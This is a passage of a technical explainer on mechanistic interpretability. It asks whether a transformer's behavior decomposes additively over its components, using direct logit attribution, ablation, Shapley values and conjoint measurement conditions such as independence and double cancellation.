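# Testing whether a neural network's behavior is the sum of contributions from its parts

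## Parts, behaviors and sums in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's behavior arises from its internal parts. Much of this work ends by assigning each part a number for its contribution to the answer, such as 1.2, 0.5 or −0.3, with the contributions adding up to what the network did. Whether such numbers exist for a given behavior is partly an empirical question. Representational measurement theory, a branch of mathematical psychology and economics, gives the conditions that a set of ordered observations must meet to be represented as a sum. Applying the theory to a network requires some knowledge of how the network computes and how researchers switch off its parts.

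### From text to log-odds

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

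Each head and each MLP computes a vector from the current one and adds it on, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They also show that the combined output of the heads in one layer is a sum. It is usually described as the heads' results stacked together and multiplied by a single output matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. This is algebra, so it holds for any weights. But each part computes its output from the running total, so a change early in the network also alters what later parts add.

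After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) uses the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...", which is sensibly continued with "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In a simplified example, the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3.0 for "Bob", 1.5 for "Alice" and 0 for "the". The exponentials are 20.09, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 25.57, so the probabilities are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The odds of "Bob" against "Alice" are 20.09 to 4.48, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.5, which equals the difference between their logits and does not depend on the logit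 for "the".

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average over the vocabulary. A difference between two logits needs no such correction, which is one reason experimenters often use the log-odds of a right answer against a wrong one as the behavior measure, the single number by which they compare outputs. However, Erramilli notes that some other token may outrank both answers, which the log-odds will not show.

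### Direct logit attribution

Because the final vector is a sum, the log-odds can be split into one term for each component. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately. Direct logit attribution scores a component that added the vector v to the residual stream by the inner product ⟨v, d⟩, where d is the unembedding vector of "Bob" minus that of "Alice". The score is large when v points toward Bob and away from Alice. In the example, the log-odds of 1.5 might break down into 0.1 from the embedding, 1.2 from one head, −0.3 from another and 0.5 from an MLP. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much their scores change between contrasting prompts.

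Just before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by its standard deviation. This complicates the sum because the standard deviation depends on all the components at once. The standard fix, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) spells out, is to hold the standard deviation at its value from the actual run. The rescaling is then linear, and the contributions add.

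Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, split the logits of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, into contributions from heads and MLPs. They note that the resulting scores cover only each component's direct contribution. A head may matter mainly because later layers use what it added. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) treats this as a separate, indirect effect, defined as the total effect of changing a component minus the direct effect.

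A high score can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues start from scores of this kind and pass the credit backward through the network. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task, as a constant term would. So a large contribution to the sum doesn't establish that the behavior depends on the component; testing that requires removing the component.

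### Ablation and patching

In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the network run on from there, so that later layers respond to the change. The replacement can take several forms, and *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists the usual ones:

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in place of the output.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a sample of prompts.
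- Resample ablation puts in an output that the component produced on some other input, drawn at random from a pool.

These are different experiments and can give different results. Zeroing may put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. Erramilli found this in a small transformer compiled from a known program, in which one coordinate recorded that a pattern was present and another that it was absent. Setting both to zero meant the pattern was neither present nor absent, which is impossible, and the output then predicted the right answers worse than a constant guess. Erramilli treats the poor predictions as an artifact of the ablation.

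Mean ablation is gentler because it keeps whatever is common to all prompts and removes only what varies, but it can be too gentle or uninformative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, mean ablation of either of two quite different sets of heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The verb-conjugation study favors resampling, on the ground that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that really occur. No replacement seems to suit every purpose, so any test of additivity has to define "off" and use that definition throughout.

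An ablation also has to remove the part the experimenter means to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a natural way of coding a zero ablation, which overwrites one slice of the attention block's output. By that point the output matrix has already mixed the heads together, so the slice doesn't correspond to any single head. On a copying task, this method's results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

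Activation patching resembles resample ablation, except that the experimenter deliberately chooses the other input. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with the names changed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts the component's corrupted value; denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean value. Their effects need not be equal and opposite, because noising changes the component while the rest of the network is in its clean state, and denoising changes it while the rest is in its corrupted state. Patching from another input also differs from zeroing within a single run. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) treats the gap between their effects as a difference between two operations, and does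 not treat either as an estimate of the other.

These interventions can be partial. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from the clean value to the corrupted one. An experimenter can also multiply an output by one half.

### Tables of combined interventions

Testing whether contributions add requires varying two or more parts together, because ablating one part at a time cannot show it. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Each part that varies is a factor, its possible states are its levels, and the table of results has one cell for every combination of levels.

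Erramilli's measurements on the Alice and Bob task give a small real case. In GPT-2 small, three primary "Name Mover" heads push the output toward the right name. Eight backup heads do similar work and matter more when the primary ones are missing, an instance of what researchers call self-repair. Switching off the primary heads lowered the log-odds of Bob against Alice by 0.463, switching off the backups lowered it by 0.350, and switching off both lowered it by 1.869. If the intact model favors Bob by 1.5, a starting value that Erramilli picks for illustration, the table looks like this:

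| Log-odds of Bob against Alice | Backup heads on | Backup heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Primary heads on | 1.500 | 1.150 |
| Primary heads off | 1.037 | −0.369 |

If the two effects added, the bottom right cell would be 1.5 − 0.463 − 0.350 = 0.687, and Bob would still be ahead. It is actually −0.369, so Alice is ahead. The usual summary of such a table is its mixed difference, which is the value with both parts on, minus the value with only the first on, minus the value with only the second on, plus the value with neither on. Here that is 1.500 − 1.150 − 1.037 + (−0.369), or about −1.06. It would be zero if the parts added on this scale. The illustrative starting value of 1.5 doesn't affect the mixed difference because it cancels.

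The same four-term expression explains why noising and denoising can disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a single component as one factor and everything that bypasses it as the other, each either clean or corrupted. Noising measures the component's effect when the rest is clean, and denoising measures it when the rest is corrupted. The difference between the two measurements is the mixed difference.

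The number of cells in a table grows quickly as factors are added. Two factors with three levels each need nine cells. Testing every on/off combination of the eleven heads in Erramilli's two groups would need 2,048 cells, and doing the same for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need more than 10^43. In practice, researchers therefore vary whole groups of heads or test a sample of the combinations.

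### Numbers from an order

The mixed difference of −1.06 is in logits, and that choice of unit is open to fair objection. If Erramilli had recorded odds instead of log-odds, the mixed difference would have been different, but the order of the four cells would have stayed the same. Measurement theorists start from orderings like this one and work out which numbers they justify.

Length is the textbook case, and Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace its formal treatment to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. One can see which of two rods is longer by placing them side by side, and can form a new rod by joining them end to end. Neither step requires numbers. A representation theorem states conditions under which one can assign every rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and a joined rod gets the sum of its parts' numbers. Some of these conditions can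 be checked, such as the requirement that when three rods are joined, it makes no difference which two are joined first. A uniqueness theorem states how much the assigned numbers can vary. For length, any two correct assignments differ only by a positive factor, as measurements in meters and feet do.

This construction requires laying things end to end, which many quantities do not allow. There is no obvious way to join two sensations of loudness, or two preferences, so that the result counts as their sum. In a 1940 report, a majority of a British Association for the Advancement of Science commission concluded that fundamental measurement was impossible in psychology because the field lacked such an operation.

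Conjoint measurement, developed in the 1960s, solved this problem. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1983). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964, with weaker and purely algebraic assumptions. Luce recalls in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (1996) that the aim was to extend measurement to the behavioral and social sciences, where operations like joining rods seemed scarce.

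Their idea was to drop the joining and look at things that vary in two respects at once. Narens and Luce mention pairs of sounds, one to each ear, which a listener orders by loudness, and amounts of food at various delays, which an animal orders by preference. Write (a, p) for the combination of level a of one factor with level p of the other. An additive representation assigns a number f(a) to each level of the first factor and g(p) to each level of the second, such that

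(a, p) ranks at least as high as (b, q) exactly when f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(q).

We can use one factor to measure the other. If raising the sound level in the left ear exactly makes up for a certain reduction in the right ear, those two steps count as equal in size. Repeating this with the same reduction marks off a series of equal steps in the left ear, much as copies of one rod mark off a ruler. This works only if the order meets certain conditions, chiefly that inequalities still hold after we cancel the terms common to both sides. With enough levels, the numbers are unique except that we can add a separate constant to f and to g and multiply both by the same positive factor. The theory also covers products, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. A standard example is mass, which equals volume times density.

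*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes representational measurement as one foundation for evaluating AI, where whole systems are ordered by the relation "at least as capable as". The same theory applies inside a single network. Anyone with access to the model can fill in a table of combined interventions and rank its cells, even though copies of an attention head can't be laid end to end like rods when measuring length.

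For Erramilli's two groups of heads, the order from highest to lowest is both on, primary only, backup only, neither. If the primary heads are assigned 2 when on, the backups 1 when on, and either group 0 when off, the sums are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the observed order. The table therefore has an additive representation, even though the effects are more than a full logit away from adding up. Four cells constrain the assigned numbers only loosely, so 5 and 1 would work as well as 2 and 1.

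## Sums that always exist and sums that could fail

The effects of the primary and backup name-mover heads miss adding up by more than a logit, and yet their table has an additive representation. Both statements can be true because "the behavior is the sum of the parts" can mean at least four things:

- An identity within one run: the amounts that components wrote during a single forward pass add up to the log-odds of that pass.
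- A share-out: some rule divides the total among the components so that the shares add up to it, whatever the network computes.
- A best fit: a regression finds the scores whose sums come closest to the results of many ablations.
- A law: every level of every factor has a number, and the sums of these numbers put all combinations of levels in their observed order.

Every network has an identity, a share-out and a best fit for any measurable behavior, although the fit may be poor. The law is the only one of the four that the order of outcomes can refute.

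### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose component A adds 1 to the log-odds of the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds 1 minus that amount. On an ordinary run, A writes 1 and B writes 0. If an experimenter zeroes only A, B writes 1 and the log-odds stay at 1. Zeroing only B also changes nothing, because B was already writing 0. The log-odds fall to 0 only when both are zeroed. This pattern is an OR gate, and B is an idealized backup head.

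The table compares the four outcomes with the predictions we get from three of the sums if we read each score as the amount lost when its component is removed.

| | Both on | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity within the intact run (A 1, B 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share-out (A 0.5, B 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best linear fit (A 0.5, B 0.5, constant 0.25) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

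The identity comes from direct logit attribution, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. These scores describe the intact run exactly. Chen and colleagues extend the method deeper into the network by also holding every attention pattern and MLP activation at its value from the run, so that scores inside the network split into sums as well. Holding more values fixed extends the identity to more of the network, but it still describes only a run that has already happened and gives no information about what B would do without A.

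### Shares that add up by definition

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the components are the players, and v(S) is the behavior measure when only the components in the set S are on. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the formula to the neurons of a network. With n components, component i receives

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

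where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. There is an easier way to think about it: switch the components on one at a time, note how much the total changes when i comes on, and average over every possible order. If A comes on before B, A brings 1 and B brings 0. If B comes on first, it's the other way round. Each component averages 0.5.

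Shapley values always add up to v(all on) − v(all off), a property that *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) calls efficiency. Within any single order, the changes from one step to the next add up to the difference between the end and the start, whatever v is, and averaging over orders preserves this. So we learn nothing about the network from seeing that its Shapley values sum to the right total.

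Shapley's rule is not the only one whose contributions always add up exactly. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a three-variable example in which Shapley's rule assigns each variable one third. Using one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders assigns 1 to the last variable and 0 to the others, which also adds up exactly. For the OR gate, a fixed order assigns everything to whichever of A and B comes on first.

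A set of axioms singles out Shapley's rule. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists efficiency, symmetry (relabeling the players only relabels their shares) and linearity (the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares). According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), for any two of these axioms, some other rule satisfies both but not the third, so Shapley's rule is unique only if all three are required. The axioms are sensible requirements for dividing money, but they apply to the rule rather than the network, so no network could violate them.

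Real heads in GPT-2 small show the same problem in a milder form. Applying the formula to the earlier table gives the primary name movers 0.99 and the backups 0.88, which add up to the full loss of 1.87. But switching off only the primary name movers causes a loss of 0.46, and switching off only the backups causes a loss of 0.35. Each loss is less than half of that group's share.

According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), Shapley values closely approximate a model's output only when interactions are additive, and a quantity called the Shapley residual measures how far they depart from additivity. Computing the residual exactly takes 2^d evaluations for d features, so people usually approximate it.

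### The best fit may be a bad one

Ordinary least squares on the four cells of the OR gate gives each component a coefficient of 0.5, with a constant of 0.25. The predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.82, which many fields would consider respectable. But the fit implies that removing A while B is present lowers the output by 0.5, when it actually leaves the output unchanged.

The coefficients also depend on how often the experimenter ablates, even when the network stays the same. If each component is off in half of the runs, independently of the other, the best coefficient is 0.5. If each is off in a tenth of the runs, it is 0.1, because B is then nearly always present to compensate when A is off. This second fit predicts 0.91 for a single ablation, where the true value is 1, and 0.81 for the double ablation, where the true value is 0.

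In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted such models at scale. In a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, they zeroed 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the filters. For each image, they then fitted one score per filter so that the scores of the surviving filters would add up to the classifier's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. On sets not used in the fitting, predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. Scores obtained by ablating one filter at a time reached only 0.34.

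Shah and colleagues say that a linear model is misspecified for a network like this, and a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variance unexplained. The fit also got worse under conditions further from those used to fit the scores. On a smaller classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

Even a very high correlation wouldn't settle whether the parts add. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed a table of error-free, purely multiplicative data with eight levels of one cue and three of another. These are its first and last columns:

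| | First cue at 1 | First cue at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second cue at 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Second cue at 2 | 20 | 34 |
| Second cue at 3 | 25 | 32 |

Raising the second cue raises the outcome on the left of the table and lowers it on the right. No monotone rescaling can remove this reversal, because rescaling keeps the order of all outcomes. A linear model still correlates with the full table at 0.930, even though it gives the second cue an effect of +1.5 per step everywhere and the actual effect runs from +5 in the first column to −2 in the last. The multiplicative model, fitted in the usual way by taking logarithms, reached only 0.899, although the data really were multiplicative. Birnbaum also built the opposite case, a perfectly additive table on which the multiplicative model did better (0.998 against 0.933). In both cases the wrong model correlated better because the cues' given numerical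 values were used instead of values estimated from the table.

### A law for every combination

An additive representation ignores correlations and looks at order. Suppose there are n factors, and let y(a₁, …, aₙ) be the behavior measure when factor 1 is at level a₁, factor 2 at level a₂, and so on. An additive representation consists of n functions f₁, …, fₙ, each of which assigns a number to every level of its own factor, such that for any two combinations of levels

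y(a₁, …, aₙ) ≥ y(b₁, …, bₙ) exactly when f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ) ≥ f₁(b₁) + … + fₙ(bₙ).

With two factors, this reduces to the conjoint-measurement condition on f(a) + g(p).

"Exactly when" means that the larger outcome must have the larger sum and that equal outcomes must have equal sums. For a finite table, this is equivalent to saying that some strictly increasing function M turns every outcome into the sum for its cell. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, use this version to contrast conjoint measurement with analysis of variance. Analysis of variance tests whether the outcomes themselves are sums of row and column effects, while conjoint measurement tests whether any monotone rescaling would make them so. Because the second requirement is weaker, failing it is a more serious failure.

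The outcome of an OR gate can't be written as f + g, where f depends only on whether A is on and g depends only on whether B is on. With A on, the outcome is the same whether B is on or off, so f(on) + g(on) = f(on) + g(off), and therefore g(on) = g(off). With A off, the outcome is higher when B is on, so g(on) > g(off), which contradicts the first result.

But this refutation depends on exact ties. Suppose A writes 0.9 instead of 1, and B supplies 90% of whatever is missing. The outcomes are then 0.99 with both on, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Assigning each component 1 when on and 0 when off gives sums of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which match the order of the outcomes. So two almost perfectly redundant components have an additive representation, even though removing either one lowers the outcome by 0.09 and removing both lowers it by 0.99. A pass on four cells is therefore weak evidence,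 and it doesn't measure the size of an effect in logits.

### Free and clamped components

Before filling in a table, an experimenter must decide how later components behave when A is zeroed. The experimenter can let them respond to the change or clamp them, forcing each to produce the output it had on the intact run.

With B clamped at its normal output of 0, the log-odds are 1 with both parts on, 0 with A off, 1 with B off and 0 with both off. These values fit a sum exactly, with A contributing 1 and B contributing 0, so the table no longer shows the redundancy.

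The same thing happens in any transformer. Let cᵢ be what component i normally adds to the log-odds before the final normalization, and rᵢ what its replacement adds. If no component responds to changes in the others, the log-odds before normalization are a constant plus either cᵢ or rᵢ for each component, because the residual stream is a sum. A network with random weights would pass this test as easily as a trained one, so passing it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

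Normalization is the one complication. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small. They calculated the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizing again. Across 1,000 sequences of text, the average gap was 49% of the average true effect. They then fine-tuned the model with fixed constants in place of the standard deviations used for normalization. This raised its prediction loss slightly but reduced the gap to zero, which means that a fully clamped test on an ordinary transformer would be testing its normalization.

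When the remaining components are free to respond to a removal, whether the effects add up is an empirical question. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the name-mover heads with components frozen and with them free. The intact model favored the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three primary heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because the backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their intact outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. With everything free, removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

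Normalization explains little of this. When Gong and colleagues also held the normalization at its intact values, about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects remained. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup, such as B in the OR gate, can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement made in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

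*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that other components' responses to an ablation are artifacts of the damage. This matters because one argument for clamping those components is that leaving them free mixes such artifacts with A's own contribution. The experiments used four chat models judging whether statements were true, and moved one or two key neurons by graded amounts between their values for a true statement and its false counterpart. For 68 of 81 later directions (neurons or similar units), the contribution to the verdict was approximately linear in the strength of the key neurons' signal, and in 52 of these it rose as the signal weakened. On the paper's account, such units also counteract the signal in the intact model, and what looks like repair is a reduction in this counteraction. B's output is likewise linear in A's, since B writes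 1 minus what A wrote, but the table is still not additive because switching B off removes an amount that depends on A.

If the responses are part of how the network normally works, a test that clamps them leaves out part of what it is supposed to test. Clamping is more useful after a test has failed, to find the cause. If the parts' contributions add up once the backups are clamped, the backups caused the failure.

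Free networks can also pass the test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from known programs with Tracr, a tool that stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. The interaction between a component and the rest of the network was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of the transformers, but not in the other 30.

### When a decomposition is meaningful

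The case for demanding a law, and not settling for an exact total or a decent fit, can be set out in steps:

1. A claim about how a particular network works has to rule something out. A sum that exists for every possible table of outcomes rules out nothing.
2. If two equally exact ways of dividing the total give different numbers, the numbers reflect the analyst's choice of rule as well as the network. So a contribution that belongs to a component has to be nearly unique, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.
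3. People use contributions to judge what would happen if they removed or weakened components, often in combinations that nobody has run. The numbers therefore have to predict untried combinations.
4. So a decomposition is a meaningful statement about the network only if it could have failed, is nearly unique, and predicts combinations that played no part in producing it.

The first step of the argument seems the easiest to attack. Shapley values always exist, so their existence is uninformative, but the values differ between networks. If B had no effect, A would get 1 and B would get 0, so a result of 0.5 each rules that case out. This objection is correct, and a Shapley value of 0.5 is a true average of what A adds over the orders in which the components could be turned on. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that this average doesn't justify saying A supplies half of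 the behavior.

When a table of on/off ablations adds up exactly on the measured scale, Shapley values, regression coefficients and single-ablation effects are equal. But for the OR gate they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and for the primary name movers the Shapley value is about twice the single-ablation effect. Such a disagreement is easy to check for and is a sign that the parts don't add on that scale, although some rescaling might still make them add.

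Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching several components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. With all these terms included, the sum is exact for any table, so it is again an identity. An analyst can predict the effect of an untried combination only by assuming that some of the terms are zero, and that assumption can be wrong.

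### The pragmatic objection

Many useful summaries satisfy no such law. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed evidence that weighted sums predict better than expert judgment even when the weights are crude. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated at 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48. Nobody supposed that academic success is literally a sum of those three terms. Psychologists call a model of this kind "paramorphic" when it simulates a person's judgments without describing how the person reaches them.

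Scores for network components can be useful in the same way. Shah and colleagues used their fitted scores to choose eight of the 22,720 filters to zero, which cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while overall accuracy stayed about the same. They also corrected a single misclassified image by zeroing three filters. On this view, if people can use the scores to find the right filters, it hardly matters whether a representation theorem supports them.

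That is a fair answer for someone editing a model. Shah and colleagues confirmed the effect of each edit by measuring accuracy afterward, so they needed the scores only to choose which parts to edit.

But Dawes's explanation of why linear models work draws on measurement theory. Dawes argues that they do well when each predictor has a "conditionally monotone" relationship to the outcome, meaning that higher values of the predictor favor the same result whatever the values of the other predictors. A footnote divides this condition into independence and monotonicity and cites the measurement literature for both. An experimenter can check these conditions in a table of ablations, and they can fail even when the correlation is high. In the last column of Birnbaum's table, for example, raising the second cue lowers the outcome, although the linear fit predicts an increase.

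The objection is weakest when the score is the only evidence. Someone who decides that B is irrelevant because its score is 0, or that removing A would weaken a behavior by half, is predicting the result of an ablation that nobody has run. For the OR gate, both conclusions are wrong even though the scores add up perfectly.

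## Independence and double cancellation

In Birnbaum's table, raising the second cue helps in one column and harms in another. This reversal violates the simplest condition an order must meet to have an additive representation. Measurement theorists call this condition independence, or single cancellation, and it is unrelated to statistical independence. One factor is independent of another if the order of its levels is the same at every level of the other factor.

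Let (a, p) again stand for component A at level a and component B at level p, and let "≥" mean "ranks at least as high as". A is independent of B if, for any levels a and b of A and any levels p and q of B,

(a, p) ≥ (b, p) exactly when (a, q) ≥ (b, q).

If an additive representation exists, this has to hold:

1. If (a, p) ≥ (b, p), then f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(p).
2. The term g(p) is on both sides, and striking it out leaves f(a) ≥ f(b).
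3. Adding g(q) to both sides gives f(a) + g(q) ≥ f(b) + g(q), so (a, q) ≥ (b, q).

Every step can be reversed, which proves the converse. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that B must be independent of A. Experimenters have to check both, because either can hold without the other, as Nygren (1983) points out in *Investigation of an Error Theory for Conjoint Measurement Methodology*. In Birnbaum's table, for example, raising the first cue raises the outcome in every row, so the first cue is independent of the second, but the second isn't independent of the first.

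### Reversals in a two-by-two table

When components A and B are each on or off, the table contains two comparisons of A's levels, one with B on and one with B off. Ignoring exact ties, independence can fail only if these comparisons disagree, meaning A helps in one setting and harms in the other.

If neither component reverses in this way, the table always has an additive representation. Each component then has a better level and a worse one. The cell with both better levels ranks highest, the cell with both worse levels ranks lowest, and the two mixed cells fall in between. We can assign 2 to the better level of whichever component does more on its own, 1 to the better level of the other, and 0 to both worse levels.

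In the tables for the name-mover heads and the pair of nearly redundant components, removing a part never improved the output, so both had additive representations despite their interactions.

The pure case of a reversal is XOR ("exclusive or"), where the output is 1 if exactly one of the two components is on:

| XOR output | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 0 | 1 |
| A off | 1 | 0 |

With B off, switching A on raises the output from 0 to 1, so f(on) > f(off). With B on, switching A on lowers it from 1 to 0, so f(on) < f(off). No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so no monotone rescaling can make the output additive.

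Contribution scores do badly on this table because they give both components 0, even though changing either one changes the output in every setting. A adds 1 if it is turned on before B and −1 if it is turned on after, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. The best linear fit also gives both components a coefficient of 0.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction for people who study decisions, illustrates a reversal with gourmets, most of whom prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. It also reports a common reply, that such failures are almost always due to a poor choice of attributes. If a diner wants variety from one day to the next, for example, variety should itself be an attribute. An interpretability researcher could respond to XOR in the same way by merging A and B into one component, or by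 describing the output in terms of whether their states match. That may well be a better description of the network, but it no longer assigns A and B separate contributions.

Reversals can also occur when one component scales another's effect. If the scaling factor is always positive, a larger input still gives a larger output and independence holds. If the factor is sometimes negative, the order reverses in those cases. Nygren notes that a factor of zero produces a degenerate case, in which the output is the same whatever the other component's level. Zero-ablating a component that acts as a gate creates this case. The other component's levels all tie in the "off" row and differ everywhere else, which strictly speaking violates independence. Turning the gate down to a tenth of its strength would keep the levels in order.

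### Joint independence

With three or more factors, independence also applies to groups of factors. A and B are jointly independent of C if the order of their combinations is the same at every level of C. The proof that additivity implies joint independence is the same as for single factors. If f(a) + g(p) + h(r) ≥ f(b) + g(q) + h(r), where h assigns numbers to the levels of C, the inequality still holds when we replace h(r) on both sides with h(s) for any other level s.

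Single factors can pass while groups fail. Suppose A adds 1 to the log-odds, B adds 2, C adds 4, and a later component adds another 2 whenever A and C are both on:

| Log-odds | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 4 |
| A only | 1 | 7 |
| B only | 2 | 6 |
| Both A and B | 3 | 9 |

Each of the three components raises the log-odds in every setting of the other two, so each is independent on its own. But B without A gives higher log-odds than A without B when C is off (2 against 1), and lower log-odds when C is on (6 against 7). An additive representation would have to satisfy both f(on) + g(off) < f(off) + g(on) and the opposite inequality, so none exists.

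An experimenter who varied only two components at a time, holding the third fixed, would find an additive representation for every resulting table. The failure appears only when the two columns are compared. Removing A from the intact network does more damage than removing B (leaving 6 rather than 7), but once C is gone, removing B does more damage than removing A (leaving 1 rather than 2). Researchers often rank heads by how much damage their removal does. If they expect such a ranking to hold beyond the intact network, they are assuming joint independence, even if they don't claim that the heads' contributions add up.

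Terminology varies. Bouyssou and Pirlot call an order "weakly independent" if each factor passes the test on its own, and "independent" only if every group of factors passes. They add that not every group needs to be tested separately when the factors have a rich enough set of levels.

Nygren measured how often groups of factors fail independence when every single factor passes. Nygren generated 1,000 random rankings of the 27 cells in a table with three factors at three levels each, then rearranged each ranking until every single factor satisfied independence. Joint independence still failed in about 5% to 8% of the comparisons, depending on which factor was held fixed. All the failures were trade-offs, in which each combination was better on one of the two factors. A-only against B-only is such a comparison. When one combination is better on both factors, independence of the single factors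 already determines the order.

### Double cancellation

Trade-offs also matter when there are only two factors. A three-by-three table has 36 pairs of cells. If we know the order of each factor's levels, independence determines the order of 27 pairs. In the other nine, moving from one cell to the other raises one factor and lowers the other. An additive representation restricts which combinations of orderings these nine pairs can have, although any single pair could be ordered either way.

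The restriction is called double cancellation. Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, sets out the form in which Luce and Tukey made it an axiom. With c as a third level of A and x as a third level of B:

if (a, x) ≥ (c, q) and (c, p) ≥ (b, x), then (a, p) ≥ (b, q).

The derivation adds two inequalities where the one for independence used only one:

1. From (a, x) ≥ (c, q) we get f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(c) + g(q).
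2. From (c, p) ≥ (b, x) we get f(c) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(x).
3. Adding these gives f(a) + g(x) + f(c) + g(p) ≥ f(c) + g(q) + f(b) + g(x).
4. Both f(c) and g(x) appear on each side. Striking them out leaves f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(q), so (a, p) ≥ (b, q).

Double cancellation is named for the two terms that cancel in the argument. The argument adds the numbers that an additive representation would have to assign, not the measured outputs, and shows that two observed comparisons imply a third. If the third comparison comes out the other way, no additive representation exists.

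### A table that passes independence and fails double cancellation

Suppose an experimenter sets two components to off, half strength and full strength, and ranks the nine outputs from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest):

| Rank of output | B off | B half | B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A half | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A full | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. More of either component always gives more output.

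Now consider three trade-offs:

- **Lower:** is it better to have A at half and B off, or B at half and A off? A's side wins, 3 against 2.
- **Upper:** is it better to have A at full and B at half, or B at full and A at half? A's side wins again, 8 against 7.
- **Whole:** is it better to have A at full and B off, or B at full and A off? B's side wins, 6 against 5.

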